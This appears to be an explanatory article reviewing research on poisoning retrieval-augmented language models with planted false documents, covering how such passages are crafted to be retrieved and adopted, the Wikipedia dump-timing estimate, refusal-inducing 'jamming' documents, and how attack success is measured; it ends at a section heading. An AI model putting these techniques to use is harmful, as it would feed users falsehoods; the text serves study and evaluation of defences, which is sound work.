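# Corrupting the factual answers of retrieval-augmented models with planted false documents

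## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and where false ones get in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. Developers adopted it because a model's training stops at a fixed date and because models sometimes invent facts. Search services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do chatbots that answer from a company's own files.

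Because the model is designed to answer from retrieved documents, anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to change its answers without altering the model. Researchers call this knowledge corruption, knowledge poisoning or corpus poisoning. A planted document is a text with a false claim that someone puts where the system will find it, in order to change an answer.

### The two steps

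The system searches a collection of texts called its corpus, which may hold Wikipedia, news articles or a firm's manuals, usually cut into short passages. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words.

No model can read that much for each question, so a component called the retriever first ranks the passages by relevance. Most of the retrievers in this research are "dense" ones, which contain two neural networks known as encoders. One encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers. The other turns each passage into a vector of the same length. Training places a question's vector close to the vectors of passages that answer it. The relevance score of a passage is then

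$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(T_i)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is the $i$-th text of the corpus $D$, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) or cosine similarity, which divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, and the question came out as (0.6, 0.8). A passage at (0.5, 0.9) would score 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02, and a passage at (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70, so the first would rank higher. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

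The retriever passes on the $k$ highest-scoring texts, the top-k:

$$E_k(Q; D) = \mathrm{TopK}_{T_i \in D}\ S(Q, T_i)$$

In the second step, the model receives the question and these texts and writes its answer, $A = \mathrm{LLM}(Q, E_k(Q; D))$ (notation from Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ToxicRAG*). The number of retrieved texts, $k$, is small. Zou and colleagues set it to 5 by default, so in their main test the model received five texts from a corpus of more than 2.6 million.

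Neither formula accounts for whether a passage is true. A high score means that a passage is close to the question in subject and wording, so a false passage can score high as easily as a true one. The model then has only the retrieved texts and its prior knowledge, meaning what it would answer from training alone. Some systems use an older keyword method, such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. A planted document then has to be worded differently to rank well, but keyword scores don't distinguish true passages from false ones either.

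### One example, followed through

Zou and colleagues illustrate the attack with the question of who heads OpenAI. Their corpus contains a passage that names Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive since 2019 and another about Tim Cook, who became chief executive of Apple in 2011. The retriever picks the Altman passage, and the model answers "Sam Altman".

Suppose an attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook instead. The question about OpenAI is then the target question, and "Tim Cook" is the target answer. The attacker adds a short passage claiming that Cook moved to OpenAI as chief executive in 2024. The next time a user asks the question, the passage scores highly because it concerns the right company and post. It enters the top-k, and the model answers "Tim Cook".

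A planted document has to meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It has to be among the top-k documents retrieved, and it has to lead the model to the target answer. They check the second condition by showing a model the planted document alone. A passage that merely repeated the question would meet only the first condition, because it would rank near the top but change almost nothing. A persuasive false story about Cook would fail the first condition if the retriever left it at rank 400. Anyone who measures an attack should therefore record the two separately, since a low overall success rate may come from failing either.

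Because $k$ is fixed, each false passage that enters the top-k displaces a text that would otherwise have been retrieved. If an attacker plants five passages and $k$ is 5, the Altman passage may not be retrieved at all, leaving only the model's prior knowledge to counter the false claim. A large corpus gives little protection, because a passage about OpenAI competes only with the few texts on the same subject. A million passages about botany do not lower its rank.

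### Three routes to the model

Researchers most often study false documents that enter through a corpus other people can edit. Wikipedia is the standard case, but Reddit and similar forums are also examples, and a company's employees may be able to add files to the store that its chatbot searches. To show that the Wikipedia case is realistic, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate is narrower than it first appears.

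Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so developers who want its text download a dump, a copy of the whole encyclopedia published on fixed dates (for English, the 1st and 20th of each month). Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the false version stays in that dump permanently. Carlini and colleagues worked out how often an attacker could get a false edit copied before it was reverted. The copying programs go through articles in order of ID number at a steady speed, so an attacker can use the previous dump to predict when each article will be copied, in most cases to within roughly 30 minutes. The researchers also measured revert times in 18 months of edit records and found that about 32% of reverts took more than an hour.

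For each article, they took the probability that a false edit would still be in place when the copy was made, counting it as zero if the edit would have come too late. They averaged this over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average, 0.065.

If someone made one well-timed edit to every article, an estimated 6.5% of the false edits would end up in the dump. The researchers made no edits, on ethical grounds, and they say that rate limits and IP bans would probably keep a real attacker from reaching that share. An attacker targeting a single article would have, on average, about one chance in fifteen per attempt. The odds may well be better, because the calculation is conservative and allows only one try per article. The attack by Zou and colleagues needs only a few successful edits. In other languages the estimate runs from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22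 of the 35 non-English editions that Carlini and colleagues examined were easier targets than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

The estimate applies to systems that search a dump. A system that fetches the live article is exposed only until someone reverts the edit. In the same data, about half of reverts come within five minutes and 90% within a day, but those percentages cover only the edits that somebody noticed. Slow, plausible distortion can last much longer. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) cites the Croatian Wikipedia, which carried a nationalist bias for at least ten years. A company's document store may have no volunteers watching it.

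A planter who cannot edit a corpus can publish a web page. Many assistants now search the web when asked a question and pass the results to the model. The web is then the corpus, and a search engine's ranking replaces the score $S$. Zou and colleagues mention fake news posts and purpose-built websites as ways to plant false documents. Nobody has to approve the page, but it must outrank every other page on the subject under a ranking that the planter cannot inspect. Buying an expired domain may help, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already do this routinely to exploit the trust still attached to the name.

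In the remaining route, the user copies an article, an e-mail or a report into the conversation and asks about it. The user, rather than a retriever, selects the text, so the retrieval condition holds automatically, and the false text may be the only text the model receives. But the planter has to get the text to a person who will pass it on, and cannot control what that person asks. There are fewer published measurements for this route than for planting documents in corpora. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 works up to April 2026 and deliberately leaves out attacks confined to the user's prompt. Of its 64 attack papers, 42 concern material planted before retrieval.

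### What the planter knows and cannot touch

Someone who plants false documents might be a vandal, a propagandist, a seller who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain brand, or a person spreading a rumour that a company is near bankruptcy. When researchers measure these attacks, the motive matters less than what they assume the attacker can do.

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the planter chooses the target questions and answers and can add a set number of documents for each question, five by default. The planter cannot read the corpus, see the model's parameters or send the model questions. In the black-box setting, the planter also cannot see the retriever's parameters or query it. In the white-box setting, the planter has the retriever's parameters and can use them to tune a document's wording. The white-box setting is plausible because many operators use a retriever that anyone can download.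 Nvidia's ChatRTX, for example, comes with a public one by default.

Lu and colleagues limit the planter more tightly, to one document per target question and no access to the retriever or the model under attack. They state that the planter also cannot delete or alter genuine documents or change the retriever, the model or the user's question. They leave open whether any given system would let an outsider add a document. An attack success rate (the share of target questions to which the system gives the target answer) is normally based on the assumption that the document is already in the corpus. A rate of 90% therefore does not mean that a stranger has a 90% chance of changing what a particular chatbot answers.

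The most generous assumption is probably that the planter knows the question. Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both build each document around the exact wording of the test question. A real planter would know the subject but have to guess the phrasing. Some researchers avoid this assumption. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, gave their attacker only a sample of similar questions and tested on questions the attacker had never seen, though the attacker had white-box access to the retriever.

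None of the planted documents in these experiments contain commands. A command to the model hidden in a retrieved text is called an embedded instruction, or indirect prompt injection, and works by a different mechanism.

### Why this differs from poisoning the training data

A false document can also do damage earlier, by entering the model's training data and affecting its parameters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean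 text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

In both RAG and training, a small, fixed number of planted documents can be enough however large the whole collection grows, but the reasons differ. In RAG, the top-k cut discards nearly everything else before the model sees it, whereas in training the model processes all the clean text and still learns the trigger. The figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues can't be used as the number needed to teach a model a false fact, because they planted a behaviour tied to a trigger rather than a fact.

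An operator has to repair a planted document and a poisoned model differently. A planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it, and only from the time the system indexes it until somebody deletes it. Every copy of a poisoned model has the fault. More training on clean data may weaken it. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened the effect in a related experiment, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. A tester can usually tell the two cases apart by asking the target question with no documents attached. If the model then answers "Sam Altman", and answers "Tim Cook" only when the planted passage is present, the passage is the cause.

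The same edit can do both kinds of harm, because a Wikipedia dump that contains a false sentence may go into a training set as well as a retrieval corpus. Carlini and colleagues made their Wikipedia estimate with training data in mind.

### How the research developed

Attacks of this kind are older than today's chatbots. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, added altered Wikipedia passages to a corpus of a million genuine ones. When the false passages targeted the test questions, the best system's share of exactly correct answers fell from 62.30% to 29.52%. Du and colleagues tested fact-checking systems, which judge a claim against retrieved evidence. They used a text generator called Grover to write ten false articles per claim. On claims that the genuine evidence refuted or left open, one system's accuracy dropped from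 73.05% to 28.59%, and a single false sentence in the evidence lowered it to 34.80%. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) sorted such tampering into types, including hiding relevant evidence and planting misleading evidence. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write one false document per question, for a corpus of up to 21 million passages, and also tested GPT-3.5 as the model that answers.

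Zhong and colleagues attacked only the retriever. They altered passages word by word until the passages scored highly for as many questions as possible, which left the text close to nonsense. They tuned fifty such passages on general-knowledge questions, and at least one reached the top 20 for more than 94% of questions in both a financial collection and one drawn from an online forum. The method failed completely against BM25. Such passages can spoil a search, but they contain no answer for a model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues tried them against a full RAG system, the retriever returned them almost every time, but the model gave the target answer to only 1% of questions.

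PoisonedRAG, which appeared in 2024 and was peer reviewed for the August 2025 USENIX Security conference, combined the two lines of work. Its documents have to rank highly and also carry a chosen false answer. PoisonedRAG claims to be the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. That is fair if it refers to the explicit pair of conditions but generous if it refers to the idea, since researchers had been experimenting with false documents since 2021. Several later attacks have tried to use fewer documents. PoisonedRAG used five per question, while the attack by Lu and colleagues and the single-document attacks they compare it with use one.

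## Setting up the test and counting success

To measure how easily planted documents change a system's answers, a tester asks the same questions several times and varies only what the model reads. The tester first chooses questions with checkable answers and one false answer for each. The tester then records the model's answers with no documents, with clean documents, and finally with the planted documents added. Such tests usually follow PoisonedRAG, and later papers have reused its three datasets and often its scoring rule.

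### Questions and false answers

Zou and colleagues took their questions from three public collections. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia. HotpotQA also relies on Wikipedia, but its questions require combining several facts. MS-MARCO uses web pages collected through Microsoft's Bing search engine. The researchers drew ten closed questions at random from each collection, ran the experiment, and repeated it with ten new questions until they had used 100 from each. A closed question has one short factual answer, such as the date when the iPhone SE came out. The researchers avoided open questions because they needed to count successes, and essay-length answers are hard to mark as simply right or wrong.

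Random sampling can still include questions without a fixed answer. Lu and colleagues sampled from the same three collections, and their examples include what counts as early fall, how much a ballet dancer earns, and when the new season of *Gotham* comes out. Each of these has several defensible answers. A tester should remove such questions before the first run, because removing them after seeing the results can bias the score.

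Each remaining question needs one false answer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer at random, checked by hand that it differed from the true one, and generated another if it did not. The false answer must then stay the same for every attack being compared. Some falsehoods are easier to believe than others, and Lu and colleagues warn that changing them between attacks would confuse the difficulty of the falsehood with the strength of the attack.

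The wording of the false answer also affects scoring. One question in the PoisonedRAG tests asks how many seasons the series *From Dusk till Dawn* has, and the target answer is "2". A program that searches for "2" would also match "2016". Another question asks whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers came from England, with Roth as the false answer. A correct answer that mentions both writers would also match. Distinctive false answers that do not appear in the question avoid both problems.

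### Control runs

The run with no documents measures the model's prior knowledge. The run with clean documents gives the clean accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly before anyone plants false documents. A tester needs both, because it is harder to mislead a model that can already answer correctly without documents than one that can't. With the researchers' default model, Google's PaLM 2, clean accuracy was 70% on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. The published paper reports no run without documents, so a reader can't tell how many of those questions the model could have answered from its training alone.

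Clean runs also reveal target answers that appear without any attack. Lu and colleagues count a success only if the system did not already give the target answer before planting. Zou and colleagues did not make this correction, but one of their comparisons gives a rough idea of its size. They planted texts that repeated the question but made no false claim, and the target answer still appeared for 3% of the questions from Natural Questions, 6% from HotpotQA and 2% from MS-MARCO.

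A planted document may do some of its harm simply by displacing a genuine text. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested this for documents meant to stop a model from answering. Their system normally retrieved five texts, so in the control run they planted nothing and retrieved only four. On Natural Questions, 10% of the questions that Llama-2-7B had answered then went unanswered, compared with 66% when the planted document was present. The figures were 0% and 39% for Vicuna-7B, and 5% and 47% for Mistral-7B. The content of the planted document therefore caused most of the lost answers. Someone testing for false answers could run the same control.

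Tests can also check whether planted documents affect questions that the attacker did not target. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions from Natural Questions after planting their documents. In the black-box setting, the planted texts affected retrieval for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. In the white-box setting, they affected retrieval for 0.9% of the questions and changed 0.4% of the answers.

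### Planting and asking again

For each target question, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five false claims, asking for 30 words each. If a claim failed the generation condition, GPT-4 tried again, up to 50 times. It needed 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset. Because $k$ was 5, the planted texts could fill every place in the top-k.

Testers should read the planted texts before using them, because flaws in the texts can make a system look more resistant than it is. Zou and colleagues found two such flaws in their own. Some texts contained the correct answer. One was supposed to convince the model that the CH3COO- ion is the sulfate ion, but it mentioned that the ion is typically known as acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Other texts set the false claim in an alternate universe, which gave the model a reason to reject it.

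The operator's standing instruction to the model matters too. PoisonedRAG told the model to give a short answer from the retrieved texts and allowed it to say that it did not know. Shafran and colleagues also told the model not to use any prior knowledge. A model that follows this instruction cannot use what it learned in training to reject a false passage. A test of a real system should use that system's own instruction.

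In the black-box setting, the attack on PaLM 2 succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The eight were versions of PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all from 2023 or earlier, so their scores do not predict how a current system will behave.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes a different attack, which spreads its false evidence over linked documents. On the same three datasets, it succeeded on 80% to 86% of questions with GPT-3.5, 83% to 90% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 82% to 88% with Grok 4 Fast, so the newer models were slightly more vulnerable, if anything. Both newer models have since been superseded.

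### From a success rate to lost right answers

As a formula, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\ E_k(Q_i;\ D \cup G)) = R_i\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of target questions, $R_i$ is the target answer to question $Q_i$, and $G$ is the set of planted documents added to the corpus $D$. The bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.

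The formula covers every target question, including those the system answered wrongly before the attack, so the ASR can be higher than the share of right answers lost. On Natural Questions, the system answered 70 of the 100 target questions correctly before the attack. Afterward it gave the target answer to 97 of them, an ASR of 97%. The system therefore lost between 67 and 70 right answers, depending on how many of the other three questions it answered correctly both before and after.

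The same reasoning works for any test. If clean accuracy is $a$ and the success rate is $s$, the share of right answers lost, $L$, must satisfy

$$a + s - 1 \ \le\ L\ \le\ a$$

provided that $a + s$ is at least 1 and no response counts as both right and false. For the three PoisonedRAG datasets, the black-box results with PaLM 2 give these ranges:

| Dataset | Right answers before planting | Target answers after planting | Right answers lost |
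|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70 | 97 | 67 to 70 |
| HotpotQA | 80 | 99 | 79 to 80 |
| MS-MARCO | 83 | 91 | 74 to 83 |

The remaining successes on Natural Questions, between 27 and 30 of them, came from questions that the system was already failing. These can still do harm, because a system that used to admit ignorance and now states a falsehood has become worse. If it has only replaced one wrong answer with another, it is about as bad as before. The published averages do not separate these cases, but a tester who keeps the answers to each question from every run can count them exactly instead of estimating a range.

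### Deciding whether an answer counts

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response, a method known as substring matching. They do this because requiring an exact match would reject "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" when the expected answer is "Sam Altman". Substring matching takes very little computation, and two testers who apply it to the same responses will get the same score.

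To check substring matching, the researchers read five models' responses on Natural Questions themselves. In the black-box setting, GPT-4's ASR was 97% by substring matching and 92% by human judgement. Human judgement also lowered the ASR for GPT-3.5 from 92% to 87%, but raised it for PaLM 2 from 97% to 98%. The largest gap was for Vicuna-7B in the white-box setting, at 96% against 88%. Human judgement gave the lower figure in eight of the ten comparisons. Zou and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, which is fair for judging whether the attack usually works, but gaps of this size matter more when ranking attacks or models.

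Substring matching makes errors in both directions. One question asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, with John Williams as the target answer. GPT-4 replied that Williams wrote it in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality. The response contains "John Williams", so it counted as a successful attack. When asked how many seasons the series *From Dusk till Dawn* has, GPT-4 wrote "two". The attack had worked, but the program searched for "2" and recorded a failure. Because such errors partly cancel out, a net gap of five points may come from more than five wrongly scored answers.

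*GuardRAG*, an October 2026 paper on defences, still uses substring matching to check for both the target answer and the correct one. GPT-4's reply about the *Phantom* would therefore count as both a successful attack and a correct answer, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

Human readers can tell a claim from a denial, but they are slow, have to agree on rules, and should not know which attack or model produced a response. Having another language model judge the responses is cheaper. Lu and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model the question, the answers from before and after planting, and the target answer, and asked it whether the later answer presented the false claim as true. Refusals counted as failed attacks, as did answers that mentioned the claim only to deny it.

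To check this judge, three researchers independently labelled 300 examples and settled disagreements by majority vote. The model agreed with the majority on 285 of them. Simple agreement can mislead when most examples have the same label, because a judge that always answered "success" would often be right. Lu and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

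$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. On Natural Questions, the judge and the humans agreed on 96 of 100 examples, and chance alone would have produced about 60, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.90. It was 0.81 on HotpotQA and 0.92 on MS-MARCO. Across the three datasets the judge wrongly recorded eight successes and missed seven, so its overall rate was almost identical to the human one.

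That is good evidence that this judge is accurate on these answers. But the same DeepSeek model also wrote the planted documents, and Lu and colleagues note that their check can't rule out mistakes that the model and the annotators share. A judge that works well on short answers may also do worse on long ones. Testers who change the judge or the type of answer should label a new sample by hand.

### What a single rate hides

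The responses do not fall neatly into successes and failures. The invented replies below answer the *Phantom* question after the false documents have been planted, and the target answer is John Williams.

| Response | Substring matching | Rules of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "John Williams wrote it." | Success | Success |
| "Some sources name John Williams, others Andrew Lloyd Webber." | Success | Unclear |
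| "One text names John Williams, but that appears to be an error." | Success | Failure |
| "I don't know." | Failure | Failure |
| "Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it." | Failure | Failure |

Substring matching counts all three replies as successful attacks, though they would affect a user very differently. The flat false statement gives the user no reason to doubt it. A reply that reports both names leaves the user uncertain but includes the right answer, and a warning may even help by exposing the planted text. Substring matching also groups refusals with correct answers, although a refusal leaves the user without an answer.

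Some responses fall between these types. Lu and colleagues planted a document claiming that the American animal rights movement began in 1850. In an example they present as a success, the model gave that date "according to the revised narrative". A careful reader might take the phrase as a hint to check, but many people would remember only the date. Written rules should settle such cases before scoring starts.

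PoisonedRAG asked for short answers, which leave little room for a second name. An assistant that writes several paragraphs is more likely to mention both the true and the false answer, so substring matching will probably overstate the ASR by more. Testers can avoid much of this problem by reporting the number of responses of each type alongside the ASR.

### Documents that only cause refusals

Some attackers only want to stop the model from answering, which Shafran and colleagues call jamming. A restaurant owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, and somebody with a criminal record might want questions about it to go unanswered. Jamming needs its own measure of success because its aim is different from planting a false answer. A refusal is also harder to notice than a false statement, because models often say that they lack information and a refusal contains no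 claim to check.

Shafran and colleagues planted one document per question and counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, before planting but not afterwards. They discarded questions that the clean system had not answered, since nobody has a reason to jam those. This removed between 7 and 51 of the 100 questions, depending on the model, retriever and dataset. A jamming rate therefore has a smaller denominator than an ASR over all target questions, and any comparison of the two should note this.

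The researchers first tried to detect refusals by measuring how similar each response was to a standard refusal, using the same kind of vectors that retrievers use. This method failed when Llama-2-7B wrote a long apology for being unable to say how many seasons the series *Goliath* has. The apology's similarity to the standard refusal was 0.34, while its similarity to the earlier, genuine answer was 0.78. The researchers therefore had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each response answered the question, and added a search for the words "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels on more than 90% of over a hundred responses that the researchers checked by hand. It still made odd mistakes. For example, one reply wrongly named Bach as the greatest English baroque composer, and the judge classed it as no answer at all.

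Shafran and colleagues' main method jammed between 28% and 73% of the remaining questions on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method repeatedly queries the system under attack and adjusts the document, which the attacker in PoisonedRAG could not do. They also tried it directly on three larger commercial models, where it jammed three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions per model are too few to tell which model is more resistant.

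Jamming also makes defences harder to assess. If a defence makes a model refuse whenever its documents disagree, the ASR for false answers will fall, but anyone who wants to stop the model from answering will need only to plant a document that contradicts the others. Anyone who reports a lower ASR after adding a defence should therefore also report the refusal rate and the clean accuracy.

### How much a hundred questions can show

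Most of the published rates come from about 100 questions per dataset, a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. For rates close to 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval works better than the usual textbook formula:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

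where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 97 successes in 100, this becomes (0.989 ± 0.039) / 1.038, or about 91.5% to 99%. With 92 successes, the interval is 85% to 96%. The two overlap, so a 97% attack and a 92% attack may be equally strong.

Asking the same questions in both tests makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the questions on which the two attacks differ then matter. Even so, the strongest evidence that scores of 97 and 92 could give would be five questions on which only the attack that scored 97 succeeded, and none on which only the other did. Two equally strong attacks that differed on five questions would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about one time in 16.

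The attack by Lu and colleagues beat the best rival by up to 11 points. With Llama-3-8B, the largest gap was on HotpotQA, at 80% against 69%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have faced the same questions. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the HotpotQA difference runs from about −1 to +23 points. Lu and colleagues accordingly claim no statistical significance.

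Sampling may not be the only source of error. Lu and colleagues' attack scored 88% on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B in their comparison of attacks, but 71% in their comparison of retrievers, with the same model, retriever and listed settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any of the attack's margins over its rivals, and larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of 100 questions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fix the exact versions of the models and that their software did not guarantee the same sample of questions each time.

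A tester can prevent much of this by saving the list of questions and false answers, recording the exact model version, and repeating the whole run. Using more questions also helps. A tester who draws a separate sample for each attack needs roughly 320 questions per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 92% and 97%.

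## Testing whether a planted document is retrieved

A planted document has to rank in the top-k results and then lead the model to its false answer, and wording that helps with one can hurt the other. For example, details about Apple can make a story about Tim Cook more persuasive but move its vector away from a question about OpenAI. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one that raises the retrieval score and one that states the false claim.

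### Success as a product of two chances

The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly the chance that the retriever returns the planted document, multiplied by the chance that the model then adopts its claim:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The bar means "given", so a tester calculates the second factor using only the questions for which the retriever returned the document. If the retriever returned the document for 80 of 100 questions, and the model adopted the claim in 60 of those 80, the ASR is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%.

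The formula is approximate because a system sometimes gives the target answer without any help from the planted document. If this happens for a share $b$ of the questions on which retrieval failed, the full expression is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved}) + \big(1 - P(\text{retrieved})\big) \times b$$

With $b$ at 3%, the last term adds only 0.6 points in the example above. It adds more when the target answer is a common mistake.

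The formula also assumes one planted document per question, so that it is either retrieved or not. The two factors should come from the same run. Some testers measure retrieval in one experiment and adoption in another, where they give the model only the planted document, and then multiply the results. This usually overstates the ASR, because in a real run the model also reads genuine texts. The product can also be wrong if the questions on which retrieval is easiest are also the easiest or hardest to corrupt.

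Results from Lu and colleagues show why retrieval and adoption are worth measuring separately. They planted one document per question and recorded how often it reached the top five. On MS-MARCO with Llama-3-8B, a PoisonedRAG document did so for 88% of questions, but the ASR was only 37%, which implies that the model adopted the claim in about 42% of those cases. Their own document reached the top five for only 66% of questions but had an ASR of 62%, which implies adoption in about 94% of cases. Most PoisonedRAG failures therefore happened after retrieval, while their own document failed mostly because it was not retrieved. Similarly, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a single-document attack was retrieved slightly less often than some rivals but had the highest ASR. A high rank is therefore poor evidence that an attack works, and persuasive wording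 can make up for some lost retrieval.

### Attacks that meet only one condition

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with simpler attacks, planting five texts per question each time. They measured retrieval with precision (the share of the top-k that is planted), recall (the share of the planted texts that reach the top-k) and the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

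With five planted texts and $k = 5$, precision, recall and F1 are equal. A score of 0.48 means that planted texts filled an average of 2.4 of the five retrieved places.

The table gives this retrieval score and then the ASR for each attack, with PaLM 2 as the model.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00, 3% | 1.00, 6% | 1.00, 2% |
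| Text tuned only to steer a model | 0.00, 2% | 0.00, 1% | 0.00, 2% |
| False passage alone | 0.48, 69% | 0.99, 100% | 0.36, 57% |
| False passage with the question (black-box) | 0.96, 97% | 1.00, 99% | 0.89, 91% |
| False passage with tuned wording (white-box) | 1.00, 97% | 1.00, 94% | 0.94, 90% |

Planted documents containing only the question took all five top places in retrieval every time but almost never produced the target answer. The nonsense passages of Zhong and colleagues failed in the same way. The tuned text in the second row comes from GCG, which searches for a string of characters that forces a model to give a chosen reply. GCG was developed to make models comply with harmful requests. The retriever never returned this text, so it could not affect the model's answers.

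On Natural Questions, the plain false passage had a retrieval score of 0.48 but an ASR of 69%. The ASR can exceed the score because the score is the average share of places filled by planted texts, and an attack can succeed when only one or two of the five planted texts are retrieved. Using the score as a probability in the product formula would imply that the model adopted the claim more than 100% of the time. Since the system rarely gave the target answer on its own, the retriever must have returned at least one planted text for about two-thirds of the questions or more. Testers should therefore report how often at least one planted text was retrieved, as well as the average share.

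On HotpotQA, the plain false passage produced the target answer every time, with nothing added to aid retrieval. Zou and colleagues do not say why. One likely reason is that HotpotQA questions often name the people or works they ask about, as in the question about Henry Roth and Robert Erskine Childers, so a false passage answering such a question has to repeat those names. The search-engine questions in the other two collections tend to be shorter and vaguer.

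The plain false passage is also the closest to ordinary misinformation, which isn't tailored to a particular question. The difference between that row and the black-box row measures how much an attack depends on knowing the question. It was 28 points on Natural Questions, 34 on MS-MARCO and zero on HotpotQA.

### What brings a text close to a question

A dense retriever scores a text highly if it addresses the same point about the same people or things as the question and contains little else. The retriever represents each text as a single vector, so a text that covers several subjects will usually match each of them less closely. Repeating the question's words helps because they include both the subject and the point.

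A real attacker has to guess those words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how many are needed. They planted five documents per question in two small collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633), and checked whether any reached the top ten. They did not ask a model to answer the questions. Their retriever combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older method that compares texts by which words tend to occur together.

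On 162 long SciFact questions, two words picked at random from the question got a planted document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. Two words were about a fifth of the question's meaningful words. Four words raised the rate to 89.5%. NFCorpus questions contain only about 2.5 meaningful words on average, so two words are often all the meaningful words in the question, and the high rates there are weak evidence of how well guessing works. The SciFact rates would probably be lower in a corpus of millions, because more genuine texts would share any given pair of words.

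When $k$ is large, planted texts that paraphrase the question are retrieved almost as often as those that repeat it exactly. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, replaced the exact question in each planted text with a paraphrase. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts reached the top 50, compared with 5.00 for the exact wording. On HotpotQA, all five did. The ASR fell from 55% to 45% on Natural Questions but rose from 70% to 77% on HotpotQA. Reaching the top 50 is much easier than reaching the top five, so this result does not carry over to a system that passes only five texts to the model.

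Some systems also search with words the user never typed. Zou and colleagues tested an agent, a model that works in steps and writes its own searches. For a question about the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, it might search only for the title and season. The black-box attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, well below its rates in the ordinary set-up. The mismatch between the planted wording and the agent's searches may explain part of the drop, but the agent's multi-step reasoning may also contribute, and the published rates do not separate the two effects. Tests of agents should therefore log the searches they actually send.

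### How much access to the retriever helps

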